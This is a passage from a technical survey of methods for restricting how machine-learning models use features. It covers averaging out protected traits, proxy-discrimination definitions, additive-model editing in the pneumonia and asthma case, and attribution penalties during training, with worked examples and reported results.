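| Fit with $z$, then average it out | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 |

Averaging out keeps the 0.5 that $w$ contributes by itself and discards the extra 0.8 that it would contribute as a stand-in for $z$. It loses less than half as much accuracy as deleting both features. The predictions still depend statistically on $z$, because $w$ does, so this method doesn't suit a supervisor who wants equal outcomes across groups. Evaluators of language models use a similar adjustment to remove the effect of answer length from comparisons.

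Grabowicz and colleagues call the averaged model a marginal interventional mixture. They prove that the permitted features together have the same average effect in it as in the full model. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended equally on $X_1$, $X_2$ and a protected trait $Z$, and they raised the correlation between $X_1$ and $Z$ from 0 to 1. The influence of $X_1$ grew with the correlation when they dropped $Z$ before training, but stayed close to its level in the full model when they averaged $Z$ out. Averaging $Z$ out also led to a smaller gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions than dropping it did.

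A second simulation showed a side effect of methods that require equal outcomes or equal error rates. The simulated outcome depended only on $X_2$, which had a correlation of 0.5 with $Z$. As the correlation between $X_1$ and $Z$ rose, these methods gave the irrelevant $X_1$ more influence. This offset the group difference that came from $X_2$, so the methods could use more of $X_2$ without breaking the constraint.

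Grabowicz and colleagues also ran tests on three real datasets, which covered reoffending, credit risk and income. In the reoffending data they increased the racial bias by removing 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended. Averaging out preserved the influence of the two features most correlated with the protected trait in each dataset. Most competing methods produced a smaller gap between groups, but they either used the trait directly or changed the influence of at least one of those features. These methods were also significantly less accurate. The comparisons favour averaging out partly because they measure what it aims to preserve. All the models were logistic regressions, so the results are weak evidence about deep networks.

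### When averaging out fails

The final model never receives $z$, so $z$ has no direct influence on it, however badly the first step went. The proxy's weight can still be wrong, because it depends on whether the full model separated the effect of $z$ from the effect of $w$, which can fail in several ways.

The most basic obstacle is that nobody recorded $z$. Many organisations avoid collecting data on race or disability, and a lender without those data can only delete suspected proxies or guess the trait. In the Iowa Law Review, Prince and Schwarcz list possible remedies for proxy discrimination, including requiring firms to collect data on membership in protected classes and to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. Such models would be hard to build without the data on protected classes.

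An inaccurate record causes a milder version of the same problem. In the original example, suppose the record of $z$ contains random error with a variance of 0.36. The regression then gives the recorded $z$ a weight of 0.5 and $w$ a weight of 0.4. Averaging out the recorded value leaves $w$ with half the weight it had when $z$ was deleted.

Averaging out a feature can also fail because the model has the wrong form. Suppose default is most common among the youngest and oldest applicants. A linear model can't represent that pattern with a single weight on age, but it can approximate it if a permitted column marks people without full-time work, who are more common in both groups. Age then gets a weight near 0, and the employment column picks up most of its effect. Averaging out age removes almost none of that effect, even though every applicant's age is recorded correctly.

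A more flexible model would avoid this problem, but if $w$ matched $z$ exactly, every split of the weight between them would fit the data equally well, and training could assign all of it to $w$. Near-duplicates cause much the same difficulty in small samples. In the credit example with four equally accurate rules, the result also depends on which rule the first step produces. Averaging age out of the income-only rule leaves it unchanged, but averaging age out of the age-only rule leaves a model that gives everyone the same score. Averaging also relies on the model's answers for rare combinations of age and income, and training barely constrains those answers.

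Some proxies are unfair for reasons that a model of the final decision can't capture. Grabowicz and colleagues consider a salary that itself reflects discrimination, $x_1 = s + z$, where $s$ is job-related skill. Averaging race out of the loan model doesn't correct the salary. They therefore model salary first, average race out of that model, feed the corrected salary into the loan model, and then average race out again. The method requires knowing which features discrimination has affected. It also assumes that the outcome doesn't cause any of the inputs and that no unmeasured factor affects both the outcome and an input. If the outcome and the protected trait both affected an input, the trait could appear to affect the outcome when it didn't.

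### Treatment, impact and proxy use

US law distinguishes between using a trait and producing unequal outcomes, much as one can distinguish between influence and statistical dependence. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment decisions based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 has similar rules for housing. Treating someone differently because of such a trait is called disparate treatment. In the notation of Grabowicz and colleagues, a model avoids it if $P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x, z')$, meaning that two people who differ only in the trait get the same decision.

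Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between groups, $P(y \mid z) \neq P(y \mid z')$, regardless of which features the model uses. The law allows it when the practice meets a business necessity. Sen and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's 1971 opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power* for this defence. A lender that deletes race from its model's inputs has a good defence against the charge of using race directly, but it may still have to justify the model's weight on zip code.

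As in the credit example, unequal approval rates can't settle that question, because they don't show what caused them. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that the cause is part of legal arguments, is the basis for claims of business necessity, and suggests what to repair. But proxy discrimination has no agreed definition. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys definitions, some based on statistical dependence, others on causal effects or the intentions of the people responsible.

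In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) define proxy use by combining dependence with influence. An intermediate computation in the model, such as a subtree of a decision tree or a group of terms in a linear sum, counts as proxy use if its result has an association of at least $\epsilon$ with the protected trait and an influence of at least $\delta$ on the model's output. Both thresholds range from 0 to 1.

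Datta and colleagues' examples involve a retailer that markets baby products. If it infers pregnancy from purchases and sends advertisements accordingly, an auditor can detect an association between pregnancy and the advertisements. The retailer could remove the overall association by also sending the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertising, but the program would still contain a computation that predicts pregnancy and affects who gets an advertisement. By contrast, a retailer that picks customers by purchases unrelated to pregnancy isn't using a proxy, even if it has enough data to infer who is pregnant. These cases are difficult to distinguish by their outputs, so Datta and colleagues inspect the program itself.

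This inspection can also find proxies that combine several columns. Suppose one column holds $z + n$ and another holds $n$, where $n$ is unrelated to $z$ and has nine times its variance. The first column has a correlation of only 0.32 with $z$ and the second has none, but a model that subtracts the second from the first recovers $z$ exactly. A supervisor who deleted only the columns strongly correlated with $z$ would miss this proxy. In a simulated financial application, Datta and colleagues found more proxy uses with their method than by removing features associated with the protected trait. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, adapts the definition and the search to linear regression.

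After finding a proxy use, someone must still decide whether to remove it. In the table above, the averaged model still contains the term $0.5w$, which is strongly associated with $z$ and substantially influences the prediction. Grabowicz and colleagues would keep the term because it has the same weight as in the full model. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, it is a proxy use if the thresholds are low enough, and a person has to judge whether it is acceptable. Datta and colleagues suggest that using income in credit decisions is likely to be acceptable, since income bears directly on the ability to repay.

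If the judge rejects a proxy use, the repair algorithm searches the expressions near the offending computation for ones whose replacement would bring the association or the influence below its threshold. It then replaces the one that reduces accuracy least. The algorithm provably removes the use it was given. Across four datasets and models including decision trees and random forests, accuracy declined gradually as the influence of the removed proxy increased. The approach assumes that the auditor has access to the model's code and that the operator isn't trying to evade detection. Decision trees and linear models are also much easier to break into readable parts than deep networks.

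### Fixing the direction of an effect

Sometimes the supervisor accepts a feature but wants to limit how it affects the prediction. A monotonic constraint fixes the direction. A model $h$ never decreases in feature $j$ if

$$h(x_{-j}, a) \leq h(x_{-j}, b) \quad \text{whenever } a \leq b$$

for every setting $x_{-j}$ of the other features.

In a linear model, the constraint is a non-negative weight on that input. In a neural network, a developer can use activation functions that never decrease and make every weight on the paths from that input to the output non-negative. Each step then preserves the direction of a change in the input, so the whole network does too. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, note that methods of this kind constrain the function itself rather than its explanations.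 The guarantee therefore covers every possible applicant, including those with combinations of features that never occurred in training.

A lender's rule that a higher income must never lower the chance of approval would still permit a model that used only income. A monotonic constraint can also remove a feature from the model when the data contradict the required direction. If $y = x - z$ and the supervisor requires that $z$ never lower the prediction, the regression can't give $z$ the weight of −1 that fits the data. The best permitted weight for $z$ is 0, and $w$ gets a weight of −0.8 instead.

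### Editing an additive model: pneumonia and asthma

An additive model gives the supervisor more control, because each feature contributes through a curve that she can inspect and change. The best-known example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which builds on a mid-1990s project to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

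The project also tried a method that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide on admission could have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

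The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients despite its lower accuracy. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the asthma weight and set it to zero or make it positive.

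Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but just as easy to edit. It has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ converts a probability to log odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid of scores for a pair of features, which an analyst can view as a heatmap. The model includes only the most useful pairs, ten in this case. The dataset had 46 features and 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. On the test patients, this readable model had a higher AUC (0.858) than logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846).

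The new model also gave asthma a negative risk score. Caruana and colleagues propose either removing that term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In an invented example, a patient's other scores add up to −2.2, which gives a predicted probability of death of 10%. An asthma score of −0.5 lowers the total to −2.7 and the prediction to 6.3%. Removing the term brings the prediction back to 10%, and redrawing the score as +0.5 raises it to 15%.

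Removing the term after training leaves the other curves unchanged, while retraining without the feature would let them change. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves shift when someone adds or removes correlated features. The data included chronic lung disease and wheezing, which in retraining could take over part of the asthma effect, just as $w$ took over from $z$. Each $f_j$ averages zero over the training patients, so removing it is the same as averaging the feature out on the log-odds scale, and it has the same weakness if the curves didn't separate the features properly. The supervisor also has to edit any pairwise terms that include the feature.

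The choice of how high to redraw the asthma score rests on medical judgement, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Accuracy on the test set can't guide the choice, since a correct edit could well lower that accuracy when the test patients received the same treatment as the training patients.

The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend further investigation before anyone edits those terms. Reviewing a model's curves becomes harder as the number of features grows. Their second model, which predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Rather than present them all, they examined the six terms that added most to the risk of each of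 three patients.

### Training towards a chosen curve

Claes and colleagues let the supervisor specify the shape of a feature's effect without giving up an ordinary neural network. They use partial dependence, the average prediction at each value of a feature when the other features vary as they do in the data. For a feature $x_k$, it is

$$PD(h, x_k) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{-k}}\left[h(x_k, x_{-k})\right]$$

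This is the mirror image of averaging a feature out: it keeps the feature of interest and averages over everything else. The supervisor supplies a target curve $t(x_k)$, and training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{(prediction error)} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(PD(h, x_k^{(m)}) - t(x_k^{(m)})\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between fitting the outcomes and fitting the curve at $M$ chosen values. The supervisor needs to know only the general form of the curve. For the strength of concrete, Claes and colleagues specified that it should rise with the logarithm of the concrete's age, and training estimated the slope and the intercept.

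The choice of the $M$ values mattered a great deal. Claes and colleagues compared the values that occurred in the training data with evenly spaced values over a wider range. In one test, they trained on concrete up to 15 days old and predicted the strength of 706 older samples. Networks without a constraint did badly. Constraining the curve only at ages in the training data helped somewhat with 100 training samples, but with fewer it either didn't help or increased the errors. Constraining it at evenly spaced ages brought the error close to what it was when the training data included older concrete. Results were similar for predicting the pH of inland waters from their alkalinity and other features.

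Claes and colleagues found that those gains persisted despite errors in the target curve, as long as it roughly resembled the true one. They worked with small datasets and known physical relationships, and they aimed to give a feature its proper effect, not to remove it. A supervisor who wanted to remove the effect of age could set a flat target, but in a linear model that is equivalent to giving age a weight of 0, and the model would rely on the proxy as before. A more promising use is to give a feature its correct curve, which Claes and colleagues suggest could force the network to use that feature instead of its correlates. In the worked example, a target with a slope of 1 for $z$ would leave nothing for $w$ to explain, and the developer could then average $z$ out.

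A curve of averages can also hide large individual effects. Suppose half of all applicants are homeowners and half are renters, and going from young to old raises the predicted chance of repayment by 10 percentage points for homeowners and lowers it by 10 points for renters. The partial dependence on age is then flat, even though age changes the prediction for everyone. Claes and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cancel and propose, as future work, constraining a separate curve for each individual. Even the average curve takes a lot of computation, because each point requires running the network on every training example. Using a random sample of the examples reduces the computation but gives a rougher estimate.

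## Penalising attributions during training

A supervisor who wants an image network to ignore a hospital tag can mark the tag with a mask on each image, since there is no column to delete or curve to redraw. An attribution penalty uses these masks to make the training loss rise with the attributions of the marked pixels as well as with the network's mistakes.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

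Gao and colleagues trace this approach in images to Ross and colleagues, who penalise the input gradient. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first two are

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \quad \text{with} \quad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

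The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of that class, so the term is large when the right class gets a low probability. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, which is a standard way to reduce overfitting.

The middle term is the attribution penalty. The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter in example $n$. For each marked feature, the term squares $g_{nd}$, the gradient of the summed log probabilities. An example without a mask has a row of zeros in $A$ and adds nothing to the penalty, so the supervisor can mark only some of the examples.

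Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked better here than probabilities, and the two-class case suggests why. If the network computes a score $z$ and a probability $p = \sigma(z)$, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, which shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes confident. The gradient of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, which doesn't shrink in this way. In the smooth age rule described earlier, an old applicant had a 0.993 chance of approval and a probability gradient of only 0.07, but the gradient of the summed log probabilities is about −9.9, so the model is still penalised for relying on age.

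Like the "ignore this" penalties discussed earlier, the loss shrinks gradients on restricted features but does not enlarge them on core features. Ross and colleagues point out that the right size for a core feature's gradient is unknown. It should often be small, because a confident prediction far from the decision boundary should not be sensitive to small changes in the input.

They also chose a penalty over outright removal because people draw masks imprecisely. If a mask accidentally covers part of a lung, the penalty discourages the network from using that part but doesn't prevent it.

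The penalty adds computation to training. Training normally differentiates the loss once, with respect to the weights. The middle term already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so the algorithm must also differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights. After one backward pass computes the input gradients, a second runs through both that pass and the forward pass. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) relates this to double backpropagation, a 1992 method by Drucker and Le Cun that penalises the gradients of all inputs. Models without useful gradients, such as decision trees, can't use the loss.

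### A linear example

A regression with two features shows what the penalty weight does. Let $y$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The shortcut $s$ equals $y$ exactly in the training data, and the core feature $c$ is $y$ plus independent noise with variance 1. The model predicts $w_c c + w_s s$, so its gradient with respect to the shortcut is $w_s$ for every example. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - w_c c - w_s s)^2\right] + \lambda w_s^2 = (1 - w_c - w_s)^2 + w_c^2 + \lambda w_s^2$$

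Setting both derivatives to zero gives $w_c = 1 - w_c - w_s$ and $\lambda w_s = 1 - w_c - w_s$. Therefore $w_c = \lambda w_s$, and the solution is

$$w_c = \frac{\lambda}{2\lambda + 1}, \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{2\lambda + 1}$$

The last column of the table gives the error when the shortcut takes random values with the same variance but no relation to $y$:

| $\lambda$ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Training error | Error with a random shortcut |
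|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.454 | 0.503 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No finite penalty weight removes the shortcut completely, though a weight of 10 comes close. As the penalty weight grows, the model approaches one trained without the shortcut column, so in this case the penalty has no advantage over deleting the column. It becomes useful when the restricted feature has no column of its own. Like deletion, the penalty does not stop the model from using proxies. If the data held a second, unmarked copy of the shortcut, the model could give that copy a weight of 1, and both the training error and the penalty would be zero.

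The two error columns move in opposite directions, which makes $\lambda$ hard to choose. Developers usually choose such settings by validation accuracy, which would select $\lambda = 0$ if the validation data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising the penalty weight until the cross-entropy and the penalty have similar magnitudes. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger weight the penalty overwhelmed the labels and the network did no better than guessing.

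The value of $\lambda$ that makes the error and the penalty equal depends on when in training the developer compares them. In the linear example, they are equal at the end of training if $\lambda = 0.5$, which leaves the shortcut with a weight of 0.5. Ross and colleagues plot the terms' initial sizes. If the shortcut weight starts at 0.1 and the core weight at 0, the error starts at 0.81 and the penalty at $0.01\lambda$. They are equal at $\lambda = 81$, which leaves a final shortcut weight of only 0.006.

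The right $\lambda$ also depends on the units. Multiplying the shortcut's recorded values by 100 divides its weight by 100 and the squared penalty by 10,000, so $\lambda = 10$ would then have the effect that $\lambda = 0.001$ had before. A developer therefore can't simply copy the value from another project. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, while Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, followed the same rule on small drawings and arrived at 0.001.

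### Tests with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers. Their first dataset contained 5×5 colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained without a penalty learned the corner rule every time.

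Penalising the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule. This required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. The network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of intermediate settings. Ross and colleagues tracked the switch by the location of the large gradients, so this experiment alone is weaker evidence about behaviour than a test that changes the corners.

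The penalty also affected how much data the network needed. When the masks covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4. Forbidding an easy rule may therefore mean that the network needs more examples to learn a harder one.

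The second dataset, Iris-Cancer, joined four flower measurements to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that each species always went with one diagnosis. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the test data lacked the flower measurements. After training with a penalty on those four features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

Decoy MNIST is a harder test because the restricted feature, a grey 4×4 square, appears in a random corner of each handwritten digit image. In the training images, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 gets a square of brightness 255 and a 9 gets one of brightness 30. In the test images, the shade is random. The network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, while the same design reached 96% on digits without squares. Penalising attributions to the masked squares returned test accuracy to that baseline.

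This is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because the test broke the link between shade and digit. But the masks were exact, and the shortcut never overlapped the digit. The penalty also acts only at the training examples, so the network may still use the feature on other inputs.

### Finding another explanation

The same loss can help a supervisor who doesn't know what to mask. Ross and colleagues call the procedure find-another-explanation:

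1. Train a network with an empty mask, $A_0 = 0$.
2. Compute its input gradients on every training example, and mark each feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

The result is a series of networks that may have similar accuracy but rely on different features. An expert inspects them and chooses one. Ross and colleagues often set $c$ to 0.67, which marked 2% to 5% of the gradient components in each round.

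On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, since no other rule was available. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flowers, and later ones did worse in training but better on the test without flowers. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored baseline accuracy, although by the last round some networks had started to use the squares again. On a task that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable.

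Ross describes a simple case in which the procedure fails, where two features are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone separates the classes, but the first network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that uses both. The gradients for both features are then large everywhere, so the mask immediately covers both features for every example, and every later network gets the same uniform penalty.

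His remedy is to train the networks together and penalise similarity between their gradients $v$ and $w$:

$$\text{sim}(v,w) = \frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w) + 10^{-6}}$$

Two networks with the same diagonal boundary have a similarity of about 1. The similarity is 0 if one network uses only the first feature and the other uses only the second. Joint training produced this second pair. It doesn't identify which of the two networks uses the shortcut, so the supervisor still has to know enough about the task to recognise the shortcut.

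### Which attribution to penalise

The input gradient is only one possible target. A more general loss replaces it with any attribution $\phi_{nd}$ that training can differentiate:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\,\phi_{nd}\right)^2$$

Expected gradients, from Erion and colleagues, look beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each example. They draw a second example $x'$ from the training data and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and take the gradient at a point between the two examples:

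$$\phi_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

In the smooth age rule, half the comparison applicants are young, and changing age from young to old raises the probability of approval by 0.987. An old applicant's age therefore gets an attribution of 0.49, although the gradient at that applicant is 0.07. Using a single random draw per example reduces the computation in each training step but makes the estimate noisy. The points between an applicant and a comparison applicant also may not resemble any real input.

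Gao and colleagues describe versions of the penalty that average attributions over the dataset and compare the average with one target per feature. This takes far less labour than making a mask for each example. But the average depends on which examples go into it, and positive and negative attributions can cancel out.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses contextual decomposition, which splits the values in every layer into a part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part that comes from the rest. The first part becomes the group's score at the output. The method can therefore score a whole patch at once, including effects that arise only from several pixels together. The score comes from a forward calculation, so training needs no second differentiation. However, each type of layer needs a rule for the split, and the rule can be somewhat arbitrary.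 For example, if the group contributes 2 and the rest −3 to a unit that turns negative values into 0, the output is 0, and the rule has to split that 0 between the group and the rest.

Grad-CAM works with regions instead of pixels. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, turn an image into a stack of coarse maps, each of which responds to some pattern. As *From Attribution to Action* defines it, Grad-CAM gives map $A^k$ a weight for class $y$ and then adds up the weighted maps:

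$$\alpha_y^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \Phi_y = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_y^k A^k\right)$$

Here $A^k$ is a map inside the network, not a mask, and $Z$ is the number of positions in it. In 2020, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues adapted the loss of Ross and colleagues to the last convolutional layer and, according to Gao and colleagues, added a weight for each class to handle unbalanced data. The backward pass for the attribution can stop at that layer, which saves computation. Regions are also easier for a person to read than scattered pixels. But if a network reduces a 224-pixel-wide image to a 7×7 map, each cell covers 32×32 pixels, and a small tag may share its cell with anatomy. Replacing negative values with 0 also hides evidence against a class. A coloured patch that lowers the score for skin cancer would not appear in the cancer map,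 so a penalty on that map would miss it.

*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) constrains influence functions. These estimate how a small change to a training example would alter the trained model, and through it the predictions, which is different from influence as defined earlier. They include a feature's effect on what the network learns, which the input gradient leaves out. Calculating them involves the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Even the small Decoy MNIST network has about 41,000 weights, so the full table would have about 1.7 billion entries, and larger networks require approximations.

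Shapley values divide the prediction among the features more evenly, but calculating them exactly for 30 features can require over a billion combinations. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees, and some neural networks produce Shapley values as part of their forward pass. A penalty on the observational Shapley value for age would also penalise a model that used only income, because age and income are correlated, whereas a penalty on the interventional value would penalise only the use of age.

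*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) added two Shapley penalties to LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. One penalty favours explanations that concentrate on few features, and the other favours explanations that vary little between examples. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.914 to 0.921 across five classification datasets, and average error fell from 11.78 to 11.45 across five regression datasets. These gains are small, and the reported stability of the explanations fell slightly despite the second penalty. More importantly, neither penalty targets a restricted feature. A credit model that used only age would have perfectly concentrated explanations, so a supervisor who wanted to restrict the use of age would need to penalise its Shapley value directly.

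### Coarse and learned masks

A bounding box costs less to draw than an outline, but it also contains background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, address this with a loss based on the share of positive attribution inside the box:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{box}} \max(0, \phi_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, \phi_j)}$$

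If an object fills half its box, a loss that rewards high attribution at every position in the box encourages the network to use the background in the other half. A loss that rewards the share of attribution inside the box avoids this, because the share is already 1 when all the attribution is on the object. Rao and colleagues found that networks trained with this second loss focused on the object even though the boxes included background. The loss cannot exclude a shortcut inside the box, so it works better against a distinctive background than against a watermark across the object.

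*From Attribution to Action* does not need human marks. A second network, the masker, produces a soft mask for each image. The masker learns to select regions that give the classifier high confidence in the right class when shown alone and low confidence when removed. Extra loss terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier first trains alone, so that early masks don't mislead it. Training then alternates between the two networks, and the classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

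The paper's conclusion that ready-made segmentation masks are better than none, mentioned earlier, does not fit all of its results. On VLCS, a group of four photograph collections with the same five classes, those masks lowered accuracy on all four:

| Training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| Ready-made masks | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
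| Learned masks | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

Learned masks also helped in most tests on a collection other than the one used for training. A network trained with them on LabelMe scored 96.63% on Caltech101, compared with 90.04% for ordinary training. In 4 of the 12 pairings of training and test collections, though, learned masks did worse than ordinary training.

A learned mask is also a weak form of supervision. The masker is trained to select whatever makes the classifier confident, and a hospital tag could do that very well. Its loss does not distinguish a compact shortcut from a compact core feature, so a supervisor who wants a particular restriction still has to specify it.

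### When the labels and the penalty conflict

Tao and Shokri argue that adding a penalty to the ordinary loss is itself a problem, because the penalty may push the weights in a different direction from the labels. Training can then slow down or settle on a poor solution. In the linear example with $\lambda = 1$, this conflict is present at the solution, where the error term pushes the shortcut weight up with a slope of 2/3 and the penalty pushes it down by the same amount. The conflict is harmless there because the loss has only one minimum, but a deep network's loss can have many, and some of them are bad compromises between the two terms.

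Their alternative separates the two goals by splitting each training cycle into two stages. The first stage trains the whole network on the labels. The second trains only an extra layer, which learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of a copy with everything removed except the region marked as relevant. The method uses no input gradients, so it needs no second differentiation.

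Tao and Shokri compared the methods on three small two-class problems: triangles that point up or down, cartoon foxes and cats, and two similar species of blue bird. The foxes had triangular heads and the cats had round ones, so a network that had learned the intended rule should also separate plain triangles from circles. After training on 100 foxes and cats in equal numbers, accuracy on the plain shapes was 62.3% with labels only, 60.6% with the gradient penalty and 81.3% with the two-stage method. The gradient penalty did worse than labels alone in nine of 14 comparisons of this kind, which varied the drawings, training set size and class balance.

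These results are compatible with those on Decoy MNIST, because the training sets here had between 10 and 1,000 images and no planted shortcut for the penalty to remove. Tao and Shokri also mention tuning the learning rate for their own method but not for the others, which may have favoured it. Still, the results suggest that a gradient penalty is a poor substitute for data when the network hasn't yet learned the core feature. When Tao and Shokri planted coloured squares in the training images, the two-stage method was again the most accurate on clean test images. They add that a developer who already knows the shortcut would do better to remove it from the training data than to penalise it.

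### Rationales in text

In text, the usual marks are rationales: the words that a person highlights as the reason for a label. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used them to train attention, the mechanism by which a language model updates its representation of each word with a weighted mix of the others. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(y, \hat y) + L_{\text{attention}}(1 - m, \hat a)$$

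where $m$ is 1 for words outside the rationale and $\hat a$ holds the attention weights of the last layer. The second term is a cross-entropy that rises when attention is low on the rationale or high elsewhere. The method uses rationales only in training, so the model reads ordinary text afterwards.

They trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and logical inference, with three runs of each:

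| Model | Versions with a higher average score | Of those, share with a consistent gain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

That makes 10 consistent gains in 56 combinations of model and task. Kamp and colleagues advise caution even about these gains, because three runs is a small sample. The earlier results they review are similarly mixed. Carton and colleagues (2022) found accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, while Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found that rationales did not necessarily help on data from a new source.

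Models that detect arguments tend to learn the vocabulary of the topics in their training data, a shortcut likely to fail on new topics. The clearest success came on this task, where training with rationales multiplied BERT's F1 score by 1.14 on new topics, compared with 1.01 on familiar ones. None of the other three models improved on new topics.

Kamp and colleagues expected the method to help most when the highlighted words (the rationale) were almost enough alone to give the right answer. They deleted all the other words and measured how far the probability of the right class fell, but the size of the drop did not reliably predict how much the method helped. The breadth of the rationale seemed to matter more in the hate-speech data, where several people had marked each text. Rationales that included every word anyone had marked mostly worked better than those limited to words everyone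 had marked. An overly strict rationale labels useful words as irrelevant.

Using attention may also limit what this training can restrict. Earlier layers mix information between words, so by the last layer the representation at a highlighted word can contain information from the words around it. A word outside the rationale can therefore still affect the prediction even when the last layer gives it no attention.

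## Making the restriction hold beyond the training points

A gradient penalty acts only at the training examples, so a network can satisfy it perfectly and still rely on the restricted feature. Let $s$ be the darkness of a hospital tag, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a solid one, and suppose every training film has one of those two values. A network with two hidden units could compute

$$f(s) = 2\max(0,\ s - 0.25) - 2\max(0,\ s - 0.75)$$

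The output is 0 until $s$ reaches 0.25, rises to 1 at $s = 0.75$, and stays there. The slope is zero at both training values, so the penalty is zero. But adding a tag to a film still moves the output from 0 to 1.

### What smoothing repairs, and what it costs

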